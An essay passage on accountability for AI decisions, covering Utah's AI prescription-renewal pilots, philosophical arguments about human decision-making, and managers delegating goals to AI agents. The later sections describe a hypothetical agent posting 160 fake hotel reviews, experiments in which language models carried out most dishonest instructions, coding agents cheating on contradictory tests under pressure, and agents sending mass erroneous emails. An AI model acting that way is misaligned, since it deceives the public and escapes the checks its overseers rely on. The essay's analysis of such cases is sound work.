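Suppose Nolla's app writes 500 prescriptions a month, 1 per cent of them are wrong, and physicians check 50 of the 500. Even if the physicians recognise every error they see, they have about a 60 per cent chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finding none. Five patients a month will receive the wrong treatment, and in most months the report to the state will show no errors in the sample. After six months the physicians will have checked 300 prescriptions and will have a 95 per cent chance of having found at least one error, but by then 30 patients will have had a wrong prescription.

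Sampling is much better at catching a sudden breakdown. If a software update pushed the error rate to 10 per cent, a sample of 50 would miss it only about once in 200 times, though up to 50 patients might be affected before the monthly check.

Checking a percentage of prescriptions is least effective when the company is small. With 50 prescriptions a month, a 10 per cent sample is five, and an error rate of 1 per cent would go unnoticed in 95 per cent of months. The state could fix this by requiring a minimum number of checks as well as a minimum share.

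A 10 per cent check also does little for any particular patient, since it leaves nine in ten wrong prescriptions unchecked. This matters less when errors come to light in some other way. A patient whose face peels from an acne cream will probably stop using it and complain, and the state requires physicians to review every reported adverse event. But a patient whose blood-pressure pill has stopped working may feel nothing for years. Renewals therefore need a larger sample than acne creams, but Doctronic's agreement allows a smaller one.

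### The medical profession objects

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it had started. They argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, because doses need adjusting, new drugs interact with old ones, and people can stay on outdated treatment for years.

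The state refused the next day, pointing out in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a fair answer about the program as it stood in April, but the Board was objecting to a plan whose later stages remove that review.

The Board's account of what a refill requires may also be closer to good practice than to ordinary practice. Doctronic says in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any clinical interaction with the patient. If so, the AI's questions could be an improvement. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) looks at what information clinicians usually have when they renew a drug to consider whether Doctronic should need access to a patient's existing health record. Comparing the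 AI with ordinary practice is the right way to decide whether the pilot makes patients worse off, but it doesn't show that either standard is good enough.

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine alone should have to meet very high standards, and that he did not think they could. In a commentary that TechTarget describes, Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, warned that once a health system has accepted a tool, its maker may be able to change it substantially without the same scrutiny.

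The state seems to have learned from the dispute. Nolla met the Board before its pilot began, and a physician chosen by the Board will oversee the prescription reviews.

### Must a person decide?

Most of these criticisms would not apply to a machine that had proved as good as a doctor. Some philosophers think there would still be something wrong with leaving certain decisions to it.

Christine Susienka grounds this objection in dignity and in the obligations that come with a role. One way to develop the idea is that some obligations require a person to do something herself, not just to make sure it gets done. Someone who has promised to visit a friend in hospital does not keep the promise by sending another visitor, even one whose company the friend would enjoy more. Similarly, if a doctor owes a patient her own judgement, an equally accurate judgement from a machine does not fulfil that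 obligation, because the patient gets the right drug without anyone having attended to her.

De Vita points out that high-stakes decisions have a moral side. A system might predict better than any doctor whether an unconscious patient will wake up. But whether a 2 per cent chance of waking justifies another month on a ventilator is a moral question, and it is unclear what being "as accurate as a doctor" would mean there.

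In *Automated decision-making and the problem of evil* (2023), Andrea Berber argues that machines might prevent much of the harm that bad human decisions cause. But if people hand over enough high-stakes decisions, they risk losing their standing as moral agents and becoming only moral patients, beings to whom things happen. The argument applies to a whole society. Nobody loses their moral agency over one acne prescription, so a regulator cannot use the argument to decide which pilot to refuse, though it could justify a limit on how many important decisions people give up.

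The argument from role obligations looks weak for acne cream because patients can consent to treatment without a doctor. If the doctor owes the patient her judgement, the patient can normally release her from that obligation, just as the friend in hospital can say there is no need to visit. Nolla's patients choose an app and can ask for a free consultation with a physician at any time. Their consent would be better informed if they also knew how often the app is wrong.

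Access is another reason to allow the pilot. According to Nolla's figures, reported by KDXU, the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days, 11 counties have no dermatologist, and only about a tenth of the 100,000 residents with acne ever see one. Suppose the app treats 500 people with acne who would otherwise see no doctor, and gets 4 per cent of cases wrong. Twenty people would receive the wrong cream and 480 a suitable one. The faster system in the targeting example also made more mistakes, but the risk fell on people who gained nothing from it, whereas the app's patients both bear the risk and get the benefit.

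The argument from access has limits, however. The app is open to any adult in Utah, including people who live near a dermatologist. Patients who don't use it won't always go without a doctor, since Doctronic's own proposal advertises a video visit with a physician for $39. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* gives the price of an AI renewal as $4. The $35 difference decides whether some patients take their medicine, but it is much smaller than the difference between treatment and no treatment.

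### A name on the prescription

Defenders of automation can also argue that a doctor's sign-off may add little in practice. If a doctor signs renewals in batches without reading them, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did with claim denials, then dropping the signature takes away only a false assurance. This is a good argument against signing renewals unread, but another option is to give doctors time to read them.

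In Utah, each of Nolla's prescriptions carries a clinician's name, even when no person wrote it. The state says on its FAQ page that this leaves an accountable practitioner behind every order, and that the licensing standards for clinicians are "untouched". Yet in the Doctronic agreement, the state's licensing authority promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a clinician who has no direct contact with the patient and whose only part in a renewal is to be its "named prescriber".

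Patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or cover the claims itself, so the physician's name helps an injured patient get compensation. The name does not mean that anyone considered the patient's case, and a physician who takes the blame for a prescription she never saw could become a moral crumple zone. She can fairly answer for the rules she approved for the system and for how well she supervised it, and the prescription label should make clear that this was her role. Utah already requires the record to show that an AI initiated the prescription.

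### From acne cream to an opioid

Suppose the patient wants an opioid for chronic back pain instead of a cream. A mistake could lead to addiction or a fatal overdose, and stopping the drug may not undo the damage. Consent also carries less weight, because a patient who is already dependent may accept almost any risk to get the next prescription, and some of the pills may end up with people who never consented to the risk. Patients also have a motive to mislead the system. Utah has excluded controlled substances from all its prescribing pilots, consistent with its rule of requiring more evidence as the harm from an error becomes greater and harder to undo.

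These are strong reasons for a doctor to approve each opioid prescription today. They mostly concern reliability, though, so they don't support the claim that a person must decide even if the machine is just as accurate. If a system detected deception and early addiction as well as a good pain specialist did, the case for requiring the specialist's approval would be much weaker.

A patient in severe pain whose request an AI refuses has the same claim to a hearing as an arrestee with a high risk score. In Doctronic's published results, every request that the AI did not recommend for renewal went to a physician. An AI that prescribes opioids should also send its refusals to a physician, but that would not be enough to make it safe, because approvals are dangerous too.

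### Withdrawing life support

Suppose a woman is unconscious on a ventilator, and an AI system as accurate as the best specialists predicts that she has a 1 per cent chance of waking. Turning off the ventilator would be irreversible, and she cannot consent. The stakes may seem the obvious reason that a human must decide.

The use of automated defibrillators suggests that it can be permissible to let a machine decide on treatment without a doctor. When someone collapses with a cardiac arrest, the device analyses the heart's rhythm and determines whether to give a shock, and fully automatic models deliver it without anyone pressing a button. No doctor has judged the patient's case and she cannot consent, but few people think this wrongs her. Waiting for a doctor would probably kill her, and almost everyone in her position would want the shock.

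High stakes therefore do not by themselves require a person to decide, but they do raise the standard of evidence that the machine must meet. If a harm is irreversible, the check has to happen before it occurs. A weekly review can correct a prescription for a cream that irritates the skin, but it cannot help a patient who has died. In the ventilator case, there is usually time for a person to decide, and people disagree deeply about whether a 1 per cent chance is worth taking.

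Suppose the woman had settled that question herself by writing that doctors should stop treatment if her chance of waking fell to 1 per cent or less. A hospital would still be wrong to let the system turn off the ventilator, even though the system's forecast seems to be the only thing still needed. Someone has to ask her daughter, who may know that her mother changed her mind last month. This objection is partly about accuracy, and a good enough system might ask the daughter too.

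The remaining consideration is the staff's relationship with the patient. They have taken this woman into their care, and ending her treatment is one of the gravest things they can do to her. One of them should be willing to make that decision their own, tell the family and answer for it. Susienka's argument therefore seems partly right. The doctor may defer to the machine about her chance of waking, if its record is good enough, but should not let it decide to end treatment. A patient could perhaps waive even this requirement by asking in advance for the machine to decide, though people who think we have no right to give up our dignity would disagree.

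Nolla's plans raise these questions in a milder form. Fadul told KSL that he hopes the app will treat patients from the age of 13, and that the company is exploring birth control. A parent would usually have to consent for a 13-year-old. Some contraceptive pills slightly raise the risk of blood clots, which a patient may not notice until she is seriously ill. A good record with 500 adults using acne cream would be weak evidence of how the app would perform in either case, so after each change, a physician should again approve every prescription at first.

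## A manager who hands a task to an AI agent

Utah's prescribing apps may choose only from medicines on an agreed list. A manager who uses an AI agent often sets much looser limits, stating a goal and leaving the method to the agent.

Ruth manages a hotel with 200 online reviews and an average rating of 4.1. She gives an AI agent access to the hotel's email and to travel sites, and tells it to raise the rating to 4.5 by the end of the month. The agent makes up 160 guests and posts a five-star review from each. This harms travellers who trust the reviews and rival hotels that lose bookings. Ruth neither asked for fake reviews nor ruled them out. Here the person gives the instruction and the AI chooses the act, whereas in the earlier cases a person acted on an AI's recommendation or let it apply rules that others had set.

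### Reporting die rolls for money

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on what people tell machines to do when cheating earns money. In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents and a report of ten sixes paid 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to have a simple program report for them, and they instructed it in one of three ways.

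| Who reported the rolls | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports that matched the rolls | About 95% |
| A program given explicit rules (what to report for each possible roll) | Rules that matched the rolls | About 75% |
| A program trained on one of three sets of example reports | Choosing the accurate set | About 50% |
| A program given a general goal, on a seven-point dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | Choosing "maximize accuracy" | About 15% |

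In the second study, which had 801 participants, those offered a program could decline to use it. About half delegated, and they were honest at almost the same rates.

The figure of 15 per cent probably exaggerates how many people set out to cheat. Only one of the seven dial settings counted as honest, so someone who turned the dial at random would have counted as honest 14 per cent of the time. But the main results also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers people reported instead of these categories. The dial did increase cheating, though perhaps by less than the gap between 95 and 15 per cent.

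### Profiting without asking

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that most people dislike seeing themselves as dishonest or having others see them that way. Someone who writes the rule "if the roll is 2, report 6" has to spell out the lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can get the same money while the machine generates the false report, and can still think that she only asked for a good result.

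This explanation fits the order of the honesty rates but can't fully account for them. Even when participants had to write explicit rules, honesty fell from 95 to 75 per cent, which the researchers had not expected. Such rules leave nothing vague, so handing over the act may in itself make cheating easier.

Managers are more likely to use ordinary language than a dial, and the results with ordinary language are less alarming. In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, as vaguely as they liked, for a human agent and for an AI. One participant, quoted in Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025), told the agent to do what it thought right, then added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". By participants' own account, only 25 per cent of the instructions asked for any cheating, about the same as with explicit rules.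 Independent readers put the figure at 40 per cent, so some participants may have hinted at more than they admitted. There was no clear sign that participants asked the AI to cheat more often than the human agent.

Before AI, people also used human agents to distance themselves from selfish acts. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which participants could choose someone to divide money on their behalf. They tended to choose the agents who gave away the least. In the paper's own experiment, however, delegating to artificial agents made cooperation more likely. Participants played a game in which everyone risks a loss unless the group contributes enough to a common fund. So delegation need not make people behave worse, and its effect seems to depend on both the task and the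 form of the instruction.

### Agents that seldom refuse

Human and machine agents differed more in how often they followed dishonest instructions. Köbis and colleagues gave the written instructions to 975 people, whom they paid to comply, and to the language models GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They repeated this with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed the Red Cross 35 per cent of what they declared. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. Giving human agents the instructions written for machines, and vice versa, made no real difference in the die-roll task.

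The researchers also tried adding warnings. A general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness had little effect on three of the four models. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's own instruction. A manager who knows the task can often write such a ban, but the companies that build these systems can't write one for every task.

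All four models are several generations old, so their compliance rates may be weak evidence of how today's agents behave. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, responded best to the warnings, so later models did not always do better.

The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) predicts more dishonesty as people delegate more, because developers design AI systems to please their users. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model of people choosing which AI will act for them. In the model, an AI that at first increases cooperation can eventually make cooperative people rarer, which reduces demand for that AI. But the model assumes that delegating does not change how much cheating troubles a person's conscience, so it cannot test Köbis and colleagues' explanation.

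### Instructions, limits and checks

Ruth's first duty was to give the agent specific instructions. She could have told it to write to every guest after checkout, ask for an honest review and draft replies to complaints, and she could have forbidden it to write reviews or pay for them. Such instructions take a few minutes to write, and they remove the vagueness that makes it easy for a manager to deny responsibility for cheating. They cannot cover everything, because a manager who could list every step in advance would have little need for an agent.

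She should therefore also think about how the agent is likely to reach the goal. The hotel's 200 reviews add up to 820 stars. To bring the average up to 4.5 with *n* new five-star reviews, she needs

(820 + 5*n*) / (200 + *n*) ≥ 4.5,

which means at least 160 new reviews. If the hotel usually gets 20 a month, even 20 perfect ones would raise the average only to 4.18. Ruth did not have to foresee the particular trick to see that the agent had almost no honest way to succeed.

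Pressure can make an AI agent more likely to cheat. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026), coding agents had to pass a set of tests, one of which contradicted the task's specification, so they could pass every test only by cheating. The researchers also told the agents that three earlier attempts had failed and that the team lead had criticised those attempts. That wording came from an earlier study by Ozer and Nti, in which this was the only kind of pressure that increased cheating. A manager who keeps telling an agent that it has missed an impossible target should expect a similar effect.

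Restricting what an agent can do is more reliable than giving it instructions. If Ruth's agent has no way to post reviews, it can't post false ones, though it could still email guests and offer them a free night for a five-star review. ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist* recommends setting an agent's authority task by task. For example, an agent might safely spot a discrepancy in an invoice but be unsuitable for changing a supplier's bank details.

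Two cases in Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake* show what a missing limit can cost. At an American retailer, an agent working from faulty instructions emailed over 18,000 customers in less than six hours, wrongly telling them about refunds and cancelled orders. That is at least 50 emails a minute. If the agent had needed approval after its first 200 emails, about 99 per cent of those customers would have heard nothing. At an electronics company, a similar mistake put a leading product on sale at 85 per cent off for three hours, and more than 700 customers ordered it. A rule that no discount above 20 per cent goes live without a person's approval would have prevented that. (Both stories come from an executive at a company that sells software for monitoring employees, so they may not be typical.)

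A manager has to monitor the agent's methods as well as its results. If Ruth watches only the rating, the false reviews will look like success. She should have opened the agent's log when the rating jumped from 4.1 to 4.5 in a month. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person, which makes it harder for a manager to plead ignorance.

What a company calls its AI agents may affect how carefully people check their work. The magazine SUCCESS describes a survey of 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, 23 per cent of whom said their company listed AI agents on its organisational charts. The managers reviewed identical documents containing errors, labelled as the work of an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee. At companies with agents on the chart, managers caught 16 per cent fewer errors when the label was "AI employee"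 instead of "AI tool". Across all the managers, the differences between labels were small.

### Keeping the bookings

Suppose the false reviews have earned the hotel €6,000 by the time Ruth finds out. If she kept the goal vague in the hope that the agent would cheat, she is about as much to blame as if she had ordered the reviews. If she never considered that it might cheat, she is to blame for carelessness. If she had forbidden false reviews and blocked the agent from posting, but it still posted them in a way nobody could have predicted, she may not be to blame at all.

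Even then, it isn't obvious that Ruth may keep the money. The philosopher Daniel Butt argued in 2007 that people who benefit from an injustice they did not commit can owe something to its victims. Not every such benefit creates an obligation. A glazier who replaces a smashed window profits from vandalism but owes the shopkeeper nothing. The vandal wasn't acting for the glazier, though, whereas Ruth's agent posted the reviews for her hotel, using access she gave it to pursue a goal she set. Her claim to the €6,000 is therefore weak, even if she was innocent.

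She should delete the reviews, tell the travel sites, and offer refunds to guests who booked because of the rating and were disappointed. The rival hotels are harder to compensate, because she can't tell which bookings each one lost. If she leaves the reviews up after learning about them, she is no longer innocent, because she is choosing to deceive people.

Most of this would also be true if she had hired a marketing assistant who did the same thing. Employers have long had to answer for what their staff did to carry out vague wishes. In 1170 four knights took an outburst by Henry II of England to mean that he wanted Archbishop Thomas Becket dead, and they killed Becket. The king denied having wanted this, but he did public penance.

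The comparison with a human assistant fails in several places, mostly to Ruth's disadvantage. A human assistant might have refused, as most of the human agents did when Köbis and colleagues passed on requests for full cheating. An employer who sets a careless goal often depends on that refusal without knowing it. A human assistant would also know that inventing guests isn't allowed. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* notes that such limits can stay implicit between people but must be made explicit for an agent.

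If a human assistant had cheated to earn a bonus, Ruth could say that he had betrayed her for his own ends. The agent had no bonus to earn and did what served the goal she gave it. A human assistant could also be blamed, dismissed or sued. That the agent cannot be blamed does not make Ruth more blameworthy, but it leaves the victims with one fewer party to pursue. There is no responsibility gap in this case, because Ruth chose the goal and gave the agent its access.

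Some experts think that dwelling on these differences is a mistake. When MIT Sloan Management Review asked a panel whether holding AI agents accountable requires new approaches to management, 69 per cent agreed and 25 per cent disagreed. The dissenters worried that treating AI as exceptional could distract from holding people and organisations to account. They have a point about blame, since the old principle that employers are responsible for what they set in motion covers Ruth well enough. But the majority seems right about supervision, because so much of ordinary management relies on staff who will object.

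### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers could apply for the reduction up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied. Air Canada refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to in its answer, did not allow applications after travel.

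In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, held the airline liable for wrong information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who heard the case, said this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. He found that it made no difference whether the wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

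The decision is a weak test of the argument, since Air Canada never explained why it should not be liable. Rivers also based it on negligence, finding that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore have had a defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the lawyer Sookman (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier cases about automated tools that followed a fixed program.

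The reasoning in Moffatt v. Air Canada should still extend to agents that act, because a company that lets an agent issue refunds or set prices has more control over the consequences than the customer does. But the customer must also have relied on the agent reasonably. Moffatt had no reason to doubt a plausible answer about refunds, whereas someone who sees a new flagship device at 85 per cent off might well suspect a mistake.

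### Who answers inside the company?

Moffatt could claim against the airline without knowing which of its employees was at fault. Inside a company, someone has to decide who was at fault, and managers disagree about it. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) presents a survey by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective. The survey covered 1,416 leaders and employees of large American companies, according to Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

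Entrepreneur reports how more than 1,000 business leaders answered when asked who is responsible if an agent makes a serious mistake. About a quarter each named the employee using the agent, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team. Around 10 per cent named the vendor, and about as many were unsure.

The split may be partly due to the question, because each answer fits a different mistake. The employee is the natural choice if the instruction was sloppy, the manager if the goal was impossible, the risk team if it approved access the agent should never have had, and the vendor if the software was defective. More than one of them can be at fault, and some respondents may have been thinking about who should put things right rather than who was to blame.

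More worryingly, Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm* reports that Jeremy Korst, who co-led the study, said senior leaders most often replied that they had never thought about who was responsible. If the employee assumes the risk team has checked an agent's access, and the risk team assumes the manager has, perhaps nobody has. Only 17 per cent of the managers surveyed let agents act on their own, with monitoring or spot checks, while 48 per cent required a person's approval first. That approval is a poor safeguard if the person giving it thinks somebody else is responsible for the result.

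Companies can settle who is accountable beforehand by naming an owner for each agent, as several executives quoted by ITPro recommend. One of them, Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware, says that accountability follows "ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake". On that principle, a person who approves an agent's role is responsible for how it is set up, and an employee who reviews one of its outputs is responsible only for the decision she actually had the power to make.

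The owner needs the power to change the agent's instructions and to stop it, and enough time to review what it does. Without these, the owner is only a moral crumple zone, a person chosen in advance to take the blame for something they had little control over. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* mentions research in which people blamed a human more for an AI's mistake merely because a manual mode existed. If Ruth's hotel chain named the night receptionist as the agent's owner and gave him a stop button, outsiders would probably blame him for the false reviews, even though Ruth set the target and he was busy running the front desk.
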